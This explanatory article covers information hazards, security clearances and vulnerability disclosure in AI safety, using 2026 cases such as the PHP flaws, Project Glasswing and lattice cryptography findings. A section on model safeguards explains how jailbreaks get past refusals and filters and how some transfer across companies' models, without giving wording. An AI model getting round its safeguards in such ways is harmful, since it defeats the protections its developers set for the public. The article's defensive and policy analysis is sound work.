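# Security clearances and information controls in AI safety work

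## What information hazards, classification and security clearances are

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse AI systems or the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. Researchers publish much of this work, but some of it produces material that malicious people could use to do harm, such as a working method of breaking into a computer system, a record of how an AI model answered questions about a deadly virus, or a company's plan for responding to the theft of its most powerful model.

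Governments built legal systems to control dangerous knowledge long before AI companies existed. Classification is a government's formal marking of information whose disclosure would damage national security, with rules on who may see it. A security clearance is an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information up to a given level. "Information hazard", or "infohazard", is a looser term from philosophy for the risk that spreading information will cause harm. It has no legal force, and a company, a university or a private person can face an information hazard without any official being involved.

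### AI companies, their models and the people who study them

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do. California's law on such companies, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025, available in AGORA), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Congress may replace the state's rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a federal proposal that would do so, which had not received a floor vote as of September.

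Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An unreleased model is one that its developer uses internally but has not offered to the public. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Such tests are often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

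The US government does some of this testing. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main hub for testing AI models, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. Developers often give the center versions with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Under the California law, giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so government testers can have a model that is still unreleased.

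The contributors to the report by Bengio and colleagues are fairly representative of the people who work in the field. The writers came from universities such as Oxford and Stanford and from independent groups such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat, and staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

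Most people in these places almost certainly hold no government clearance. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Barack Obama and published by the Information Security Oversight Office, requires American agencies to establish that a person needs access to classified information before starting the clearance procedure. A university researcher, or an engineer who tests a model for the company that built it, will usually have no such need. There are exceptions, probably a growing number. The testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with the US government in 2026 allow for work in classified environments, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

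### Information hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The paper sorts these risks into many types, with examples ranging from weapon blueprints to film spoilers.

This definition covers only true information. A false rumour that a safe medicine causes cancer can hurt people, but it falls outside the definition, and the remedy is to correct it. Correction does not help with an accurate genetic sequence of a lethal virus, because its accuracy makes it dangerous.

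An information hazard is a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology later turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a short guide to the term. Where nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers to speak of a "potential information hazard", and it advises against putting the label on, say, all of biology. It also notes that people often misuse "information hazard" by applying it only to information that hurts whoever learns it.

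Calling something an information hazard leaves open whether anyone should hide it. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers too. News of a flaw in a widely used program helps attackers, but it also helps the program's owners fix it. Bostrom also cautioned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

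The definition is also very wide. It covers a firm losing its designs to a rival and a person being embarrassed by a disclosure, and what counts as a hazard depends on whose interests we consider. If the police learn where a burglar is hiding, the information is a hazard for the burglar but benefits nearly everyone else. In practice people mostly use the term for large-scale harm, where Convergence Analysis also found it most useful. Below, "hazardous information" means information that could help cause serious harm to people in general, whatever its effect on the person or company holding it.

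### Four kinds of information that people keep back

Step-by-step instructions for growing a deadly virus are hazardous information because of what a reader could do with them, regardless of who owns them, how much they are worth, or whether they carry a warning.

To be a trade secret under the U.S. Code (2021), information must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, lists actual secrecy as a separate requirement. Neither definition depends on whether the information could endanger the public.

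Google's designs for its AI chips, and for the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, are an example. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing such material, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, which the theft charges did not require them to show. The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

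An embarrassing fact harms the reputation of the person or organisation it concerns. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that, for years before 2026, employees warned OpenAI's leaders that its security was lax, and some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working.

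Under Executive Order 13526, information becomes classified when an official with the proper authority decides to classify it. The information must fall into one of several listed categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods, and the US government must own it, control it, or have had it produced. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified.

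A recent AI example is the label "covered frontier model". In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and deciding which ones receive the label, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, in the National Law Review, describes the designation itself as classified.

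If a company uses its own staff and money to discover that its model can help make a weapon, the result is dangerous but usually unclassified, because the government neither owns nor controls it. If government scientists ran the same test, they could classify the result. Nuclear weapons data fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. Classified information is not always secret, because a leaked document stays classified until an official decides otherwise.

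A single item can also belong to several kinds. The weights of an unreleased model with strong hacking skills are a trade secret and hazardous, but they are ordinarily not classified while the company holds them, and they are not embarrassing. The OpenAI warnings were embarrassing, and a spy could have used them while the weaknesses lasted. Once the company fixes a weakness, the old warning about it may still be embarrassing but of little use to a spy.

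Some rules are meant to stop officials and companies from withholding embarrassing information on the pretext that it is dangerous. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Under the California law, developers must publish certain safety documents and may redact them only to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Still, a company with an embarrassing security flaw can truthfully cite cybersecurity, and outsiders have little means of telling which motive weighed more. The law partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as the underlying concern allows, and to keep the full text for five years.

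### Controls on information and controls on people

Some protective measures apply to the information itself. Markings show readers how to handle a document. A classified US document must show its level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), who classified it and why, when the classification ends, and which portions are classified. Storage rules require material to be kept in places and on computer networks that unauthorised people cannot access. Redaction removes the sensitive part so that the rest can be shared.

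Other measures apply to people. Vetting is any inquiry by a government or employer into a person's record, ties and conduct, before or during access. A clearance is the official finding that may come at the end of a government's inquiry. Need-to-know is the rule that even a cleared person sees only what a task requires. Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only after being found eligible, signing a nondisclosure agreement and being judged to need that particular information for an authorised government task. So a Top Secret clearance does not entitle a submarine engineer to read a Top Secret file about AI models.

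Need-to-know rules can also apply where nobody needs a federal clearance. For example, large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and California law exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

Both sorts of control matter because either can fail. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he had also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The newspaper's account reports no court ruling on these allegations. If they are true, the engineer was an insider, meaning a person with legitimate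 access who could steal, leak or sabotage. Barriers against outsiders would have done little to stop him, though a stricter need-to-know rule might have kept him from seeing the travel documents.

Controls on technology and controls on people can overlap. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to transfer two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Although the controls formally applied to a technology, they restricted people by nationality without assessing anyone individually, so they were neither vetting nor clearance.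 The article argues for a published framework that would vet foreign staff according to how risky their access is.

Anyone who produces or guards material of this kind has to decide what is too hazardous to release, whom to trust with it, and how to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy. Those drawbacks are already in dispute. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August 2026 and has kept it confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies must publish results or say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked for the framework's release, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* agreed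 that secret tests inspire little confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or checks car safety that way, but still thought that knowledge of offensive hacking abilities was worth keeping private.

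## How to judge whether sharing information would do harm

Deleting the dangerous details from a document can make it safe to share, but some information would be harmful even as a one-line summary. Bostrom sorted information hazards by the form in which the information is conveyed, and four of the six forms bear directly on AI.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

A data hazard is a risk from specific, detailed information, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The weights of a model with dangerous abilities are another example, since a thief who copies them can use the model without most of the knowledge needed to train it. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, counts such weights among AI's "capability keys", information that unlocks unexpected abilities without much extra computing power.

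An idea hazard is a risk from sharing a general idea, even without the details, because learning that something can be done is sometimes enough to help someone do it. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had known of an underlying fault in PHP since 2024 but had found neither a fix nor a working way to exploit it. On July 30, 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and on August 11 they identified an exploitable flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Anyone with a comparable model who heard only that they had found one would have known it was worth searching for.

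An attention hazard arises when somebody points to a particularly dangerous idea or fact, even one already in print. Bostrom explains that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm without knowing which would work best. If a country's defence planners talk mainly about viral weapons, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals.

Software patches can have the same effect. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, but few people know which lines contain flaws until a patch publicly changes them. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, compared the old and new code of React, a popular tool for building websites, after its developers had released several security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in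 30 minutes, where experienced specialists used to need days.

With a public fact, the question is whether the people who might misuse it would have picked it out on their own. Silence is not always safer, because a clumsy attempt to suppress something also draws attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

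A template hazard is the risk that people will copy an example. The information is often implicit: a firm may copy how a rival organises its work, or a young person may copy a bad role model's habits, without any written instructions. In June 2026 a researcher using the pseudonym "bikini" began posting a collection called Exploitarium, which grew to more than 30 exploits for flaws in open-source programs. The researcher had automated the search with OpenAI's models and did not warn the programs' maintainers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, the researcher said this was the best way to draw people into the field. Each exploit is a data hazard. The collection is also a template, because it shows newcomers how one person can work with AI tools and publish exploits without warning maintainers.

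These distinctions matter when someone proposes to publish with the sensitive parts removed, because redaction works well against data hazards but much less well against idea and attention hazards. A company that announces that its model can do something alarming still spreads the idea, even if it withholds the method.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research that people could misuse increases or reduces misuse on balance. They set aside accidents and the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny, so finding that publication would increase misuse is not enough to justify secrecy.

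The harm from sharing information depends largely on whether attackers would get it anyway. If they are likely to find it themselves, which people in computer security call rediscovery, or to get it from other attackers, publication adds little to the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this reasoning does not excuse a research group for publishing a result because another group will soon publish it. They say a group should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others.

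Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that nearly found it themselves, while ready-made code helps weaker teams and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

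How much defenders benefit from shared information depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will now work on it, whether a fix exists, and whether the fix will reach the people who need it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Viruses can be harder to defend against, since every attempt at a vaccine for some of them, such as HIV, has failed. Uranium enrichment is an extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country build bombs but doesn't help it build better bunkers.

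By contrast, there is a reasonable case for publishing ordinary software flaws, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws themselves.

### Why openness may protect less in AI

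In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers objected with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed the full model to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

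Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these arguments often made sense for software but that nobody had shown they held for AI. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which few would want to give up.

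Defenders might try to detect AI-made material, and publishing a model can help them build a detector. But attackers can train their systems to evade it. A tool for detecting faked voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

The most likely defenders may also learn little from a publication. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers who could probably have reached the same insight themselves. Some hostile states could too, but most wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power, so a paper with code could help them substantially. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

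The flaws that AI models found in 2026 were in ordinary software, so they test the claim that software is easy to defend, but they provide little evidence about the other half of the comparison, whether society can adapt to faked voices.

Repair has lagged far behind discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups access to its Claude Mythos model to find flaws in important software. By November Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That ratio makes the situation look worse than it is. The ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly repaired in their own products, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026).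 Many findings had also not reached the people who could fix them.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, published in May, gives a fairer figure. Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up with the reports.

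Getting a patch to users has proved harder than writing one. After the PHP Foundation released its fix on October 21, IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version. About 96% of sites whose hosting company updates PHP for them showed the fix within two days, compared with 13% of sites on cloud servers whose owners install their own updates. After two weeks, the share on those cloud servers was 23%. Some servers receive a fix without changing their version number, so the true shares may be a little higher, but the gap is still very large. It supports Shevlane and Dafoe's point that a fix spreads best when somebody can impose it centrally.

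Software has thus become harder to defend than it looked in 2020, at least where owners maintain their own machines, and it probably differs less from AI than Shevlane and Dafoe believed. Their warning against assuming that openness protects people now applies to much software too.

But secrecy now protects less, because others rediscover flaws faster. When Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store, he learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet. Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed with Linux distributors to keep a serious flaw private for five days while they prepared patches. Others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

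### A worked example

Attackers have an advantage from the time they learn of a flaw until defenders have a fix. If defenders already have a fix by then, the attackers have no advantage.

Suppose attackers would rediscover the flaw after twelve months. If the discoverer publishes immediately, the publicity leads to a fix in three months. If the discoverer reports the flaw privately, the fix takes four months, because fewer people work on it, and with less urgency.

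| Choice | R (months) | F (months) | Attackers' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | 3 | 3 months |
| Report privately | 12 | 4 | None |
| Stay silent | 12 | No fix under way | Open-ended from month 12 |
| Publish when no fix is possible | 0 | Never | Open-ended from the start |
| Keep secret when no fix is possible | 12 | Never | Open-ended from month 12 |

Private reporting is the usual practice in computer security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. The discoverer first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public hears after a set time or once the fix is ready. In this case, private reporting would be better even if attackers rediscovered the flaw after two months rather than a year, because they would have a two-month head start instead of the three months that immediate publication would give them. Publishing at once is better only if rediscovery takes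 less than one month.

Staying silent about a flaw is appealing partly because, for the first year, it looks just as good as reporting the flaw privately. The PHP Foundation came close to staying silent. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the foundation's maintainers knew of the fault for two years, did not see it as a cause for concern, and debated how to repair it without breaking other software. They were lucky that the people who worked out how to exploit it in August wanted to help.

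Where no fix is possible, secrecy delays the harm by just twelve months, and the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. The owner of a master-key system, for example, could replace the locks on the most sensitive buildings first. Even a short delay can give defenders time to act. Kembery argues that slowing a leak by hours or days can make the difference between deploying a patch and suffering serious harm.

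The dates of the PHP flaws allow a rough check. Calif identified an exploitable flaw on August 11 and the fix came out on October 21, so F was 71 days. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), so R was at most 67 days. Attackers therefore had at least four days before the fix. If Calif had published in August and publicity had halved the time to a fix, attackers would have had about five weeks.

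For individual websites, though, F ends only when the owner installs the fix. A cloud server still unpatched two weeks after the release had been open to attack for at least 18 days, and private reporting could not have shortened the last 14.

### What the example leaves out

The time until attackers rediscover a flaw is uncertain. Suppose the chance is the same every month and the average wait is twelve months. There is then a 28% chance that attackers will know about the flaw before the four-month fix is ready. Their average head start is 4 − 12(1 − e^(−4/12)), or about 0.6 months, whereas it would be zero if rediscovery always took exactly twelve months. Private reporting is still much better than publishing at once, but it carries some risk.

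The model also treats each month of advantage as equally dangerous, although attackers may know of a flaw and still fail to use it. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks after the PHP fix. More break-ins may come to light later. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that AI models tend to find exotic flaws that criminals struggle to exploit (*AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*). If so, long exposure to one flaw may matter less than a few days' exposure to another.

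Publication can make an attack more likely as well as earlier. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that his company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. A month in which everybody knows about a flaw is therefore worse than a month in which only one group does. This strengthens the case for private reporting, which may be the better choice even when others are likely to rediscover the flaw within weeks.

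If a flaw threatens ten times as many people, publishing it and reporting it privately each do ten times as much harm when they go wrong, so the better choice stays the same. The size of the possible harm matters more in deciding which flaw to fix first and whether an emergency response is worth the disruption. During the PHP scare, London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution. For a minor flaw, that disruption could easily do more harm than the attacks would.

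The size of the harm is hard to judge in advance. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos rated eight of 27 catalogued flaws as critical, but outside reviewers and maintainers upheld only one of those ratings. Several of the flaws required access that an attacker would rarely have, which is difficult to tell from the code alone.

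Leaks shorten R, because attackers can start work when the flaw is rediscovered or leaked, whichever comes first. Anyone who receives a private report could leak it. In the PHP case the leaks came in the last days, after the Foundation had begun to tell more people. A video demonstrating the flaw got out by accident, and people used AI to work out the exploit from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. The security company Chainguard published its version of the fix more than six hours early. A self-employed consultant also posted about the flaws online and later apologised, saying a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

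In the worked example, private reporting is still slightly better than publishing at once if the details leak two months in, but worse if they leak in the first fortnight. The practical answer is to tell few people during a slow repair and more only near the end. OpenAI proposed something similar after the PHP episode, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers would confirm and fix a flaw first, and organisations would get early notice according to their protective role, how long they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. The company warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". It also asked maintainers and operators how long the private period should last, which suggests it has not settled the question.

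Finally, there are usually several attackers, each with a different R. If a foreign intelligence service already knows of the flaw on the day the researcher finds it, while criminals would need the usual twelve months, publishing at once gives both groups three months to use it. Private reporting gives the intelligence service four months and the criminals none, so the better choice depends on whether an extra month of spying is worse than three months of crime. Staying silent is much worse than it looked before, because the intelligence service can use the flaw from the first day until somebody else reports it.

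## Exploits and the capabilities of unreleased models

Reporting a flaw privately works best when someone can fix it, as the makers of ordinary software usually can. An AI model's safeguards are harder to fix, and a weakness in the mathematics of encryption has no single owner who could fix it.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

The person who finds a flaw confirms that it is real, writes a report detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it, and sends the report privately to whoever maintains the software. If nobody answers, or if the flaw affects many firms' products, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which identifies the right contacts and passes the report on.

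The finder also sets a date for publication. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally gives 45 days. When the time is up, the finder publishes, with or without a patch. Without a deadline, a maintainer can postpone the fix for years, because users who don't know about the flaw won't complain.

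Meanwhile the maintainer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, writes a patch and checks whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the code. If other products contain that code, their makers join the work under an embargo, a promise to say nothing before an agreed date. On that date they all release their patches, with notices listing the versions users should replace.

The finder often withholds the technical details a little longer. Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch so that users can install it, though that month protects them less now that a language model can help an analyst turn a patch into an exploit in half an hour. In 2025 the team also began a trial to help companies that build on a flawed product prepare for a patch. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the product's name and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw.

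### Flaws in a model's safeguards

An AI company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and usually adds filters that scan requests and responses. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request that gets past these safeguards.

A model's refusals come from weights that nobody wrote by hand, so developers cannot fix a jailbreak by replacing faulty lines, as they could with an ordinary software flaw. They can retrain the model on examples of the jailbreak or add a filter that recognises it, but either step usually makes the jailbreak less reliable without ruling out reworded versions. A filter strict enough to catch every variant would also block innocent questions from biology students. There is therefore no point at which a jailbreak is fixed and safe to publish.

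A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that strings of text they had tuned against freely downloadable models also got past the safeguards of commercial chatbots. In 2024 Microsoft found a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies, and it told the other developers and adjusted its own filters before publishing a description. Coordinated disclosure like this can work if all the developers respond. It cannot help with models whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

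It is also hard to prove that a jailbreak matters. Someone who breaks into a computer can demonstrate the flaw by making the machine open its calculator, but there is no equally convincing harmless way to show that a model will explain a step in making a pathogen, because the proof would have to include the explanation. The person reporting the jailbreak could instead show the model answering a milder forbidden question, but the developer may reasonably doubt that the same method works on the more dangerous one.

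Models are easier to repair than software in one respect. When a model runs on its developer's servers, a new filter protects everyone as soon as the developer switches it on, whereas most owners of cloud servers had not installed the PHP fix after two weeks. Private reporting is therefore well worth doing for such models. The case for publishing a working exploit afterwards is much weaker than for software, and it is probably better to describe the kind of weakness without giving the wording.

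### Staged release to approved partners

Someone who finds a security flaw has to manage who learns about it. A model that can find thousands of flaws creates the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone with access to the model can use it to search for flaws. In 2026 AI companies turned to staged release, giving a model to a few approved organisations before deciding whether to offer it more widely.

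The trade publication R&D World (2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic started Project Glasswing with its Claude Mythos model. Glasswing had roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. In its first month, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners, and restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of concerns about biological weapons.

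The total of 10,000 needs some caution because outside reviewers later upheld few of Mythos' "critical" ratings. The partners' figures are more informative. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

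Mozilla patches and updates its own browser, so it could act on a list of flaws without waiting for anyone. Staged release thus favours defenders who control every step from receiving a bug report to updating users' machines. These tend to be large companies rather than the overloaded maintainers of open-source programs.

The head start lasts until a comparable model is available outside any such programme. Over about three weeks in April, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek released models whose weights anyone can download. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that small models could not yet find security flaws independently. Restricting access to approved partners will matter very little once a downloadable model can do so.

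Staged release also makes it nearly impossible to hide that the capability exists. Anthropic could hardly have enlisted 50 companies in secret. It also had good reason to want the publicity, since Koser described Mythos as a wake-up call for industries well beyond AI, but the publicity alerted attackers too.

President Trump's June 2 order asks developers to give government agencies access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 days under the earlier plan. Participation is voluntary. According to one tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading company's major releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than the 2026 gap, and a 30-day review takes up more than half of it.

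### Results of chemical and biological tests

A developer that restricts a model still has to give the public some explanation. For tests of how much a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, companies typically publish the test's name, the model's score, their conclusion about the risk, and often human experts' score. They leave out most of the questions, the grading guide, the model's answers and much of what testers did to draw out its best performance.

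These items are sensitive for different reasons. A transcript in which the model correctly solves a problem in growing a dangerous virus amounts to instructions. The test questions are less obviously hazardous, but a good test concentrates on the steps where novices get stuck, so a full set would show an attacker which steps matter. A record of the model's right and wrong answers would show which parts of the work to hand to the model. Testers often work with safeguards removed or bypassed, and a description of the method could help others do the same. Export rules can also restrict some of this material.

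Test questions are also kept secret for a reason unrelated to weapons. Published questions end up in the training data for companies' next models, and a model that has seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score.

Two tests show ways to publish evidence about dangerous capabilities without revealing sensitive information. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, from 2024, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons, with sensitive material filtered out so that the rest could be published. This makes the test easy to check, but a high score is only indirect evidence of dangerous skill. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, asks practical laboratory questions, which are kept private. It reported that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

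A score alone can still mislead if readers don't know whether the testers tried hard to get good answers, whether the experts could look things up, and what score would have worried the company. STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers this kind of information for chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they prompted the model, and how the result affected their decisions. Hardly any of that would help someone make a weapon, so safety isn't a good enough reason for a company to leave it out. Safety is a more plausible reason to withhold particular questions and answers, but a developer can still publish one harmless example and let a trusted outside reviewer see the rest.

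The score itself remains an idea hazard no matter how much the company redacts. Companies had the same problem with encryption at the end of 2026, when the most sensitive information was the fact that someone had found a weakness.

### The lattice papers

Two sets of discoveries became public within days of each other, and people kept confusing them. Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on encryption meant to resist future quantum computers. It showed the attack privately to experts before publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had also each found weaknesses in encryption already in use, which they reported to the US government and did not publish.

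Much of today's encryption relies on problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should resist such a machine. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen two main replacements that rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster, but cryptographers had long worried that attackers might also be able to exploit that structure.

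On November 16, Anthropic sent several cryptographers a set of results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Some of the recipients belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day the papers came out. The main result was a quantum algorithm whose running time, ignoring smaller factors, is n^(poly(k)·log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k.

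For a fixed k, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower than exponential growth. If n is 1,024, for example, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, whereas 2^n is 2^1024. But the full formula also has k in the exponent, which makes the number of operations enormous at the sizes people actually use. According to CIRG, even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k, so the attack's advantage for large n does not apply to them directly.

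Anthropic acknowledged that the finding was still a reason to trust structured lattices a little less in the long run. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon but was unsure whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. The other three papers, by contrast, strengthened the theoretical case for the security of unstructured lattices, which are slower.

Rumours spread for days around an announcement that should have been fairly calm. According to a timeline by the blogger thezvi, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25 that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on discoveries of this kind. By that Friday, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), he was describing a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger deployed systems, but the alarm had already spread further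 than his reassurance. On Sunday, November 29, an Anthropic engineer linked to CIRG's new website, and readers took the existence of a panel on cryptographic emergencies as a sign that an emergency was under way. The engineer then explained that the group was independent and that the post was not an announcement.

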